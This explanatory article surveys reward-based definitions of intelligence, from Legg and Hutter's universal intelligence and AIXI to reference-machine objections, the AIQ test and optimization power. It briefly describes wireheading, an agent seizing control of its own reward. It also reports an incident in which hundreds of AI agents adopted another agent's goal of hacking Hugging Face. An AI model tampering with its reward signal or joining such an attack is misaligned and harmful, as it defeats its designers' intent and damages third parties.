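# Reward-based measures of intelligence: agents without human-like goals, wireheading, and planning versus physical capability

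## What agents, goals, environments and rewards are

Reward-based measures of intelligence rate a system by the reward it collects. Reward is a number that the system receives at each step and that indicates how good its situation is. The best-known measure is universal intelligence, which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It adds up the reward that the system can expect in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path to artificial superintelligence, still states the measure in almost the same terms. Some critics agree that intelligence is about achieving goals but think reward is a poor way to state a goal. Others hold that intelligence is learning or prediction, regardless of what the system achieves.

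### Where the definition comes from

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would cover people, dogs, flies, robots and chat programs. IQ was unsuitable because it compares a person with a population, and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology. Some IQ test items are also useless for machines, since any computer can remember digits and do sums.

Legg and Hutter's survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. For *Universal Intelligence*, they looked for what ten definitions of human intelligence had in common. In all ten, intelligence is a property of an individual interacting with something outside itself. It involves success, which implies a goal, though the definitions don't specify which one. Their emphasis on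 learning and adapting implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combine these features in an informal definition, which says that intelligence is how well an agent can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter picked the ten definitions because they saw a similar perspective in them. Other definitions fit less easily. Lewis Terman, who produced the Stanford-Binet test, called intelligence the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter reply that this only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking. A statement signed by 52 experts lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter have a better answer to this one. They argue that those abilities are what lets someone achieve goals, and that a definition for all machines should name this effect and leave the causes open,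 since a machine might achieve goals through abilities that people lack. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an assessment from outside their school, welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to how well a system makes decisions across many environments.

### The loop, and a game with two coins

An agent, in this field, is a system that receives perceptions and chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. The two take turns, and the environment goes first: it sends a perception, the agent answers with an action, the environment sends the next perception, and so on. Each perception has two parts, an observation (what the agent sees) and a reward (a number between 0 and 1). The whole exchange is therefore a string

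$$o_1 r_1 a_1 \, o_2 r_2 a_2 \, o_3 r_3 a_3 \dots$$

of observations, rewards and actions. The agent's policy is the rule that takes the string so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is a rule of the same kind, which takes the string so far and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or both will show heads. The player keeps both coins, worth a dollar, if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 or 0.

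With fair coins, two heads come up a quarter of the time, one head half the time, and no heads a quarter of the time. The policy "always guess one" earns 50 dollars on average over a hundred rounds, "always guess two" earns 25, and guessing at random earns about 33. Researchers call this expected total reward the value of a policy in an environment.

Suppose the coins are bent so that each lands heads 80 percent of the time. Two heads come up in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of rounds, and exactly one head in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent. "Always guess one" drops to 32 dollars and "always guess two" rises to 64. Guessing two earns more once each coin's chance of heads passes two-thirds. Neither fixed policy does well with both kinds of coin, but an agent that counts heads and changes its guess when the count looks lopsided does. Legg and Hutter mean this sort of variation when they refer to a wide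 range of environments.

The framework does not specify what goes on inside the agent. A person pushing buttons counts as an agent, and so does a program that prints the digits of a number and ignores all input. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, consider this a real gap. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, has a standard mathematical model of an environment but, they point out, no standard model of an agent. There is not even an agreed boundary between the agent and the environment.

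### Why testers use reward

The informal definition refers to goals, but the loop contains only rewards. Rewards replace goals because the agent needs some way to know what its goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but then the agent would be good for that goal only. A tester could explain the goal in words, but this assumes the agent understands language, and a dog, for example, would understand little of the explanation.

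People who study animal intelligence can't explain a task to an animal in words, so they reward the behaviour they want with food and let the animal work out the rest. Legg and Hutter use the same method for agents in general. They say the agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, because it is always to get as much reward as possible, just as a dog's is always to get the treat. In a broader sense the goal can be anything, because the tester decides what earns the reward, such as rolling over, winning a game or solving a puzzle. The argument for using rewards instead of instructions is now weaker for AI systems that follow plain English. It still holds for dogs and many programs, and a measure meant to cover all agents cannot assume that they understand language.

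Legg and Hutter warn that when reward is the only instruction, a test does not separate solving the task from finding out what the task is. A subject can score low because it could not do what the tester wanted, or because it never understood what that was.

They cite the psychologist Thomas Zentall for this, and his later article, *The Value of Research in Comparative Cognition* (2018), has a good example of how badly it can mislead. Pigeons had learned to choose a red light after a two-second signal and a green light after an eight-second one. To test their memory, experimenters put a dark delay between the signal and the choice. The birds stayed accurate after the short signal, however long the delay, but after the long signal their accuracy quickly fell below chance. Forgetting alone should reduce accuracy only to chance, so researchers supposed that the birds remembered the signal as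 shorter as time passed, until eight seconds felt like two.

Zentall's more mundane explanation was that the pause between trials was also dark, so a pigeon waiting through a dark delay might conclude that a new trial had begun with no signal. A short signal is the closest thing to no signal, so the pigeon chose red. When he and his colleagues lit the pause so that the birds could tell it from the delay, the difference between long and short signals largely vanished. Accuracy also improved when they trained the birds with delays from the start. Much of the apparent quirk in pigeon memory came from the birds misunderstanding the task.

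The same thing can happen in the Two Coins Game. Suppose nobody tells one player the rules. She guesses at random for thirty rounds, works out that matching the coins pays, and guesses one for the remaining seventy. She can expect 10 dollars from the first thirty rounds and 35 from the rest, or 45 in total. A second player knows the rules from the start but is careless, and guesses at random in three rounds out of ten, scattered through the game. He can also expect 45 dollars. Anyone who watched the rounds in order would see the difference at once, but it doesn't show in the total.

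How much it matters that a player loses reward while learning the game depends on what the score is for. Legg and Hutter count quick learning as part of intelligence, so they can accept that a player who takes thirty rounds to work out the game should score lower. But a low total does not prove that the player lacks a particular ability.

### Goal, utility and reward

Even within reinforcement learning, "goal" has two meanings. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that it sometimes means collecting as much reward as possible and sometimes means an accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. Here it means what an agent seeks to bring about. A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes from better to worse, usually by giving each a number. A reward is a signal an agent receives. These are easy to confuse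 because they agree in a well-designed game.

They need not agree. Take a girl who wants to play a whole waltz at her grandmother's birthday. That is her goal. Her piano teacher gives her a sticker for every half-hour that she enters in her practice book, and the stickers are her reward. Her utility function is the ranking she would give if someone asked her how the birthday might go:

| What happens at the birthday | Her utility | Goal met? |
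|---|---|---|
| She plays the whole waltz well | 10 | yes |
| She plays only the first page, but well | 6 | no |
| She stumbles through the whole waltz | 3 | yes |
| She does not play | 0 | no |

The goal and the utility differ in the second and third rows. Stumbling to the end achieves the goal, strictly speaking, but she would rather play one good page. The stickers follow neither the goal nor the utility. If she practises every day for a week but forgets to write it down, she gets closer to the waltz and receives no stickers. A tester who scored her by stickers would rate that week below one in which she watched television, wrote down seven half-hours and received seven stickers.

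Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make the distinction exact. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, a history being the record of what an agent has observed and done. If the preferences are consistent in certain ways (they must not go round in a circle, for one), then a utility function exists that reproduces them. One can even turn that utility function into a reward, by paying the agent at each step the amount by which the step has changed its utility:

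$$\text{reward for a step} = u(\text{history including the step}) - u(\text{history before it})$$

However, whoever gives such a reward may have to remember the entire history. A piano teacher who had followed every minute of the girl's practice could perhaps do it, but the actual teacher sees only the latest entry in the book. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish between cases where the agent holds the goal and cases where a designer holds it and wants the agent to pursue it. The teacher's position is closer to the designer's.

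Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, which no computer could run, gets the highest possible score on universal intelligence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the original AIXI represents only agents that maximise a reward from outside, and develops a version that can pursue other utility functions.

### The three questions that divide the field

A low score on a reward-based test may mean that a system lacks ability or that it does not want the reward. If the reward is chocolate, a child who could do every puzzle but does not care for chocolate will score like a child who cannot do them. The psychologist C. L. Burt, whose definition of intelligence is in Legg and Hutter's collection, thought that a tester should try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and interest. By contrast, Legg and Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* that an agent with no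 objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be "unobservable" and of no practical consequence. With software, there is a more basic dispute about whether it has goals at all. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports the old objection that the goal belongs only to the human operator, and answers that talk of goals increasingly helps to predict what AI agents do. It notes that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up a goal they got from another AI agent, to hack the website Hugging Face. The paper asks for a definition of "goal" precise enough to measure whether a system has one.

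A system that can alter its own reward raises a different problem, which researchers call wireheading. Legg and Hutter concede that reward is an interpretation of the world, and that if an agent had complete control over it, their framework "would become meaningless", because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever. They avoid this by placing the reward in the environment. The second question is whether that solves the problem for machines that are themselves part of the world they act on.

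The third question is whether the score confuses planning ability, which is finding actions that would achieve a goal, with the physical capability to carry them out, such as strength, tools, money or access. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls that when he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, he was told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. One could answer that armies and money belong to a ruler's environment, but charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the agent and also help with many goals, as the forum discussion *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* points out. The AI pioneer John McCarthy defined intelligence more narrowly, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve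 goals in the world". Legg and Hutter include his definition in their collection, but their own leaves out "the computational part".

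## The view that intelligence is expected reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter turn their informal definition into a formula that gives every agent a single number. To do this, they must decide how to total the reward an agent collects in one environment, which environments to include, and how much weight to give each one. Most of the technical objections concern the weights.

### Totalling the reward

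An agent's value, or expected total reward, depends on the relative weight of immediate and later reward. Legg and Hutter imagine a quick agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it tries things out, then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up after 640 rounds, and after 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900.

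Researchers usually deal with this by discounting, so that each reward counts for slightly less with every round it is delayed. At a rate of 0.95 per round, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is 100 rounds away. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence can't contain a limit like that. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess, and every horizon is too short for some task. Each discount rate would also give a different definition of intelligence.

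Their solution is to restrict the environments. They include only those in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent plays. The value is then a plain sum:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is the environment, rᵢ is the reward in round i, and **E** means the average over all the ways the interaction might go. The Two Coins Game breaks the rule if it pays a dollar a round forever, but satisfies it if the prize is half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. Under this rule, each environment has its own balance between early and late reward, and the measure includes environments with every balance that a computer could calculate.

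### Which environments count

A single environment, however well designed, would not be enough to measure intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) gives a short proof for deterministic environments. If one agent's actions are recorded, a second agent that ignores everything it observes and replays them will earn the same total reward. A tester has to change the environment to tell the two agents apart.

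Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate and that keeps total reward within the bound. Without the simulation requirement, some environments would have no finite description, and most would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Environments may still involve chance, because the definition only requires that a computer could calculate the probabilities, such as the odds that a fair coin lands heads.

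Legg and Hutter answer the objection that the real universe might be uncomputable by arguing that no known law of physics, including the laws of quantum theory, is uncomputable in their sense. If one were discovered, a computable approximation of the universe would still be accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent that could handle computable environments would probably manage in the real one too.

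### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests already depend on this principle. A test that asks for the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 accepts 10 and marks 58 wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four places and 58 for the fifth.

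Legg and Hutter give an example in which a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, she gets the note, and if she says no, he keeps it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to say yes, but she doesn't know that the man will shoot her if she says yes to that one. A much less intelligent player, who has not noticed the pattern, might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence consists in doing what is most likely to succeed, given what one knows, and that even an intelligent choice can end badly. A good measure should therefore reward the use of Occam's razor on average, though following the razor will sometimes lead to disaster. Giving simple environments more weight does this, because "yes always pays" is a simpler rule than "yes pays except on the thirteenth note".

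Simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long string of random digits has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. These programs all run on a particular universal computer, called the reference machine.

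An environment of complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. This weight is the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the world.

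### The formula and a small example

Together these choices give the formula for the universal intelligence of an agent, which Legg and Hutter write with the Greek capital upsilon:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

On this view, an agent's intelligence is the sum of the values it can expect in each environment μ in the permitted set E, with each value multiplied by that environment's weight.

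Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6. A simple learner does very well in A, moderately in B and badly in C. A specialist performs perfectly in C but is useless in A and B.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's value | Learner's score | Specialist's value | Specialist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
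| B | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Total | | | | 0.258 | | 0.016 |

The learner's score is more than sixteen times the specialist's, although only the specialist can do the hardest task. Nearly 90 percent of the learner's score comes from environment A.

### From random agents to AIXI

Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments.

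Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below what they call the basic agent, which keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, it picks the action that has earned the highest average reward after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. The basic agent would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but it can exploit a simple regularity in almost any environment, including many where Deep Blue would do nothing sensible.

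They then improve the basic agent step by step. In one environment, the agent has two actions, up and down, and earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The basic agent can't discover that it should alternate, because its table doesn't include its previous action. Extending the table back two rounds lets the agent discover this.

Another environment is a playground slide. In round k, resting at the bottom earns a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but in the following round the agent slides down and collects that round's larger reward. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earn more than five times as much as resting. An agent that looks only at the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, while one that looks two rewards ahead learns to climb. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the agent that looks ahead above the one that only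 remembers, and both above the basic agent. An agent that chooses at random ranks below the basic agent, though one that tried to lose could score even lower.

These rankings are plausible, but nobody has calculated the scores. Legg and Hutter say that with more complex agents it is usually hard to prove which has more universal intelligence. They don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as a person.

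AIXI scores highest on this measure. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives simpler environments more weight. As it makes observations, it shifts weight to the environments that predicted them. Before each action, it considers every possible future in all the remaining environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI can't be run, partly because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but even if it were computable, AIXI would need far too much calculation to run.

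AIXI ranks first on the measure, but this is not independent evidence that the measure is right because, by Legg and Hutter's own account, they derived it from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. A better argument for the measure is that a high-scoring agent would have to cope with most simple environments and many complex ones, so it would be extremely useful whether or not one called it intelligent.

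### Why only performance counts

Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside an agent. The approach conflicts with two famous arguments in the philosophy of mind.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that could hold a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Block thought that such a machine would have no intelligence of its own. Legg and Hutter accept that one could challenge their measure in the same way, but they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it does well in a huge range of environments.

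In theory, an agent that follows a lookup table can score almost as well as AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for a discounted version of the measure. The table lists what AIXI would do in every possible situation during the first k steps, and after that the agent can do anything. If k is large enough, the remaining discounted reward is too small to matter. But the table would be enormous. With just four possible perceptions at each step, a table for 100 steps needs more than 10⁶⁰ entries.

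Some researchers would rule such tables out. David Dowe has argued that a machine should count as intelligent only if it has a compressed representation of its subject, and other definitions include the efficient use of limited resources. Legg and Hutter disagree. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency is important but would measure it separately, as intelligence per unit of computation.

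This is a fair answer if one has the complete score, but a real tester has results from only a limited number of environments, and a table might happen to cover exactly those. Legg and Hutter make the same complaint about a proposal to give machines human IQ tests. A program that combined separate tricks for shape puzzles, number sequences and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ and be nearly useless for anything else. How a machine gets its results can therefore matter a great deal, because it is evidence of how the machine will do on problems that nobody has tried.

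The other argument is John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in. His answers look fluent, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer program could likewise appear to understand without doing so. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, their measure already rewards it, because that situation is among their environments. If understanding never affects performance, they argue, it has no practical importance for people who want to build capable machines. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will.

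Searle could accept all of Legg and Hutter's account, because it concerns what a machine can do and not whether it understands, which was his question. They claim only that a measure of performance can leave out consciousness and similar properties, not that those properties are unreal.

### How much depends on the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter at first present this as a minor matter, because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the computer can add at most the translator's length to an environment's complexity. However, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a ten-bit translator allows the weight to change by a factor of about a thousand.

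That is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that, on a different reference machine, environment C has a complexity of 2 and environment A has a complexity of 6. The same specialist would then score 0.25, and the same learner about 0.07.

Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can depend on the choice of machine. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines are simple. They say the ranking of their basic agent and its improved versions was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

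Eight years later Hutter and Jan Leike showed that a change of weights can give AIXI a score near zero. Their simplest construction uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose new weights that give this environment, say, 99 percent of the total. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.99. The theory allows the new weights because every computable environment still has some weight.

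They also prove the reverse, that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. The proof uses a "dogmatic prior", which gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI with this prior expects to lose nearly all future reward if it departs, so it keeps to the policy and never finds out that this expectation is false. It departs only when it expects the policy to yield almost no reward. For example, if the policy is to predict every third digit of a binary sequence correctly and the others incorrectly, AIXI will keep getting only a third of the digits right, which is worse than random guessing.

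AIXI can therefore score close to the bottom of the scale if its reference machine differs from the tester's. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This also weakens the earlier claim that AIXI does well on whole classes of standard problems. In a bandit problem, where the agent chooses repeatedly among several slot machines, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI play one machine forever, as long as that machine pays something.

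There is no accepted account of what makes a reference machine natural, which makes it hard to dismiss these perverse machines as ones nobody would choose, though Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Markus Müller tried to find such an account by looking at how easily universal machines simulate each other, but proved that his method has no solution. Another idea is to require short translators in both directions between the proposed machine and an ordinary one, but someone still has to choose the ordinary one. The rule also might not exclude the bad cases. By Leike and Hutter's estimate, a dogmatic machine with its threshold set at 0.01 needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, which is short when the policy is "do nothing".

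The theorems prove that a bad choice of machine is possible, but not that switching between two reasonable machines would change the ranking of actual agents much. Whether it would is partly an empirical question, which a working test can help answer.

### Objections to the preference for simplicity

Alexander's objection to the weights is different: an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. In the example with three environments, an agent that was perfect in B and C but hopeless in A would score 0.078, less than a third of the learner's score.

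Legg and Hutter agree that short programs contribute most of the sum. Any measure that adds up scores from an infinite list of environments will have some imbalance of this kind, because if the weights have a finite total, some finite group of environments must account for nearly all of it. One can still argue about which environments belong in that group.

Alexander avoids this by treating environments as voters instead of adding up rewards across them. Each environment votes for the agent that earned more in it, regardless of the margin. With infinitely many voters, he needs a rule for which sets of environments count as a winning majority, and a mathematical object called an ultrafilter supplies one. Mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters of the right kind exist, but also that nobody can construct an example. Alexander can therefore prove general facts about his rankings (for instance,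 that under one definition of a team, replacing its members with more intelligent ones makes the team more intelligent), but he can't use the rankings to compare two actual programs. He grants that Legg and Hutter's measure is easier to work with.

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to Occam's razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, that people mean very different things by it, and that there is no serious reason to believe simple environments are more likely than complex ones. Scientists find both everywhere. For example, elementary particles make up galaxies, and organic molecules make up mammals. Dominitz and Manski add that even the defence of Occam's razor in machine learning, as the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg sets it out, does not assume that the truth is simple.

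The charge of vagueness is only partly right. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once a reference machine is chosen, but the choice of machine brings back some vagueness. The other charge is more serious, because Legg and Hutter present their weights as probabilities and call the use of Occam's razor rational. They could instead claim only that the weights define what a test should reward, without implying anything about the world. The ranking of agents would then depend on a decision by the measure's designers, and other people could reasonably decide differently.

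Ranking agents without weighting the environments would be hard. Dominitz and Manski recommend starting with a principle that almost everyone accepts: reject an option if another is at least as good in every possible situation and better in some. This principle rejects no agent, not even one that always presses the same button. Leike and Hutter prove that whenever one policy does better than another in some environment, there is also a computable environment that rewards the second and punishes the first. Weighting all environments equally doesn't help either. According to David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Some critics have used these theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply because their weights are unequal.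 They are right, but this also means that without those weights there would be no basis for ranking the basic agent above a random one.

### Attempts at a usable test

Legg and Hutter admit that nobody can use their definition directly as a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern at all. No one can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many, with the definition as the standard they are trying to approximate.

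An older test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test from the late 1990s, used some of the same ideas. People continue sequences of letters, and the difficulty of each question is measured with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. A harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, has a complexity of 12, and the answer is g. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the subject only has to predict, and never has to act or decide whether to explore.

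In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test with interactive environments, intended for any subject, whether human, animal, machine or extraterrestrial. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adjusts the complexity of its environments to the subject's level. They also suggested that a subject that acts at random should score zero.

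In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a working version that uses this zero point, called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate programs at random, symbol by symbol, and use each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so the Occam weighting happens without calculating the complexity of any environment. The AIQ is the agent's average reward.

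Their reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, to which they add a ninth that produces random values. In each round the program reads the agent's action and writes a reward, between −100 and +100, and an observation. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also run every program a second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

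They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses its actions at random.
- Freq works out the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes.
- Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard learning algorithms that estimate the long-term reward of each action in each situation.
- HLQ(λ) is similar to Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI, which learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

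Legg and Veness used 10,000 sampled programs for most agents. When each run lasted 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in exactly the order of the list. All the scores were lower in shorter runs. The other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its complicated model takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do well in short runs too, but failed. Its score rose consistently when they let it simulate more futures before each action, while a longer memory helped only up to a point.

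This is encouraging, but it isn't strong confirmation. Legg and Veness expected this order, and a test can match its designers' expectations without measuring intelligence. They acknowledge that no experiment could prove such a test correct. They found that small changes to BF, the reference machine, such as more symbols or a different order of output, made no real difference. They also say that BF was the first and only machine they tried, so they hadn't searched for one that gave the ranking they expected. Results from one machine and its close variants don't show how the ranking would change on a very different machine.

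The experiment also helps answer Alexander's complaint about simple environments. Each longer program is less likely, but there are more of them. In a sample of 200,000 programs, Legg and Veness found that a significant share were 20 symbols or longer. Programs of fewer than five symbols were dull, but by 30 symbols many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them. Each BF symbol takes roughly three bits, so 30 symbols take about 90 or 100 bits. Even if Alexander is right that complexities up to 100 determine the score, some of those environments are far from simple.

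Legg and Veness report that Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested people and a basic Q-learning program in the same small interactive environments, with three, six or nine states, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the environments followed random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. The environments did not come from a universal machine, so the result doesn't show that people would do badly on AIQ. It supports Legg and Hutter's suspicion that human intelligence is more specialised than people suppose, but someone who thinks people are obviously more intelligent than a basic Q-learning program could equally take it as a reason to distrust such tests.

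The AIQ results are for small learning programs, not today's language models. Testing a language model the same way would take much more computation. With 100,000 rounds in each of 10,000 environments, an agent has to choose a billion actions, which is trivial for Freq but not for a model that has to process text before each one. A shorter test would take less computation, but MC-AIXI's results suggest that it could also change the ranking.

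## The view that goals matter but reward is the wrong way to state them

Several researchers accept that intelligence is about achieving goals but want to score agents by what happens in the world, because agents can achieve things without receiving a reward signal. They would use a utility function instead. A beaver that builds a dam has achieved something, for example, but its environment doesn't send it a number between 0 and 1 after each step. Most of what people do is unrewarded in the same way.

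Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues for utility functions as a way of instructing machines. A utility function can capture what a set of rules is for, and it gives an answer when two of the rules conflict. (Hibbard also recommends a type of utility function as a remedy for wireheading.)

If the tester doesn't set a reward, someone has to decide whose utility function to use. Using the agent's own, the obvious choice, causes problems.

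### Optimization power

In a 2008 blog post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how far an agent pushes the world towards outcomes it prefers. One lists all the possible outcomes, ranks them by the agent's preferences, and finds the share that are at least as good as the one that came about. The smaller the share, the greater the agent's optimization power, which Yudkowsky expresses in bits:

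$$\text{optimization power} = -\log_2 \left( \frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the actual one}}{\text{all possible outcomes}} \right)$$

An outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 is worth 10 bits, and each further bit halves the share.

Suppose a woman unpacks eight books and wants them in alphabetical order. There are 40,320 possible arrangements, and she prefers those with fewer pairs of books out of order.

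| Her arrangement | Arrangements at least as good | Share | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 1 | 1 in 40,320 | 15.3 bits |
| One pair the wrong way round | 8 | 1 in 5,040 | 12.3 bits |
| Two pairs the wrong way round | 35 | 1 in 1,152 | 10.2 bits |
| A middling muddle | about half | about 1 in 2 | about 1 bit |

Nobody has to pay her for this or know how much she prefers one arrangement to another, because the sum uses only her ranking.

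A single outcome can mislead. Someone who wins a lottery with odds of 1 in 14 million scores nearly 24 bits. Averaging over many tries corrects for this kind of luck, because the same player scores nothing in almost every other draw.

A head start is harder to deal with. If the books came out of the box with only one pair the wrong way round, the woman still gets 15.3 bits for the finished shelf, although 12.3 of them were there before she started. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives a related definition that includes the missing comparison, in which an intelligent system raises the probability of outcomes that are valid but would be unlikely if events took their course. The woman would then get credit only for the improvement. But "valid" means allowed by the constraints of the domain, which is a weaker condition than "preferred". A chess player who finds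 an unusually quick way to lose has also brought about a rare and legal outcome, and to count that as a failure, one has to say what the player wanted.

### The easily satisfied agent

One could keep Legg and Hutter's sum over environments but replace the reward with the agent's own utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent whose utility function rates every outcome 1 would then get a perfect score, whatever it did. It would score higher than even AIXI, which can't get a perfect score in an environment that never gives a reward. A brick would also get a perfect score if we assigned it this utility function.

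Banning that one function wouldn't help much, because agents with other easily satisfied reward functions would still score highly. Similarly, a diner who is happy with 99 of the 100 dishes on a menu will nearly always outscore a chef who is happy with only one, even if the chef knows more about food.

Optimization power avoids this problem because it accounts for how demanding the goal is. It depends on the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one. If all outcomes are equally good, that share is 100 percent, which gives 0 bits. The diner gets about 0.01 bits for an acceptable dish, and the chef gets 6.6 bits for the perfect one.

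However, this makes it vulnerable to the opposite trick. If someone tosses a coin forty times and we assume they wanted exactly the sequence that came up, they have achieved an outcome worth 40 bits. Nobody would seriously think the coin-tosser wanted this, but the same trick works on any fixed program. The program always acts optimally under a utility function that gives full marks for doing exactly what it was going to do anyway.

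A reasonable reply is that these are not the agent's real goals, so the tester should find the real ones. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows how difficult that is from behaviour alone.

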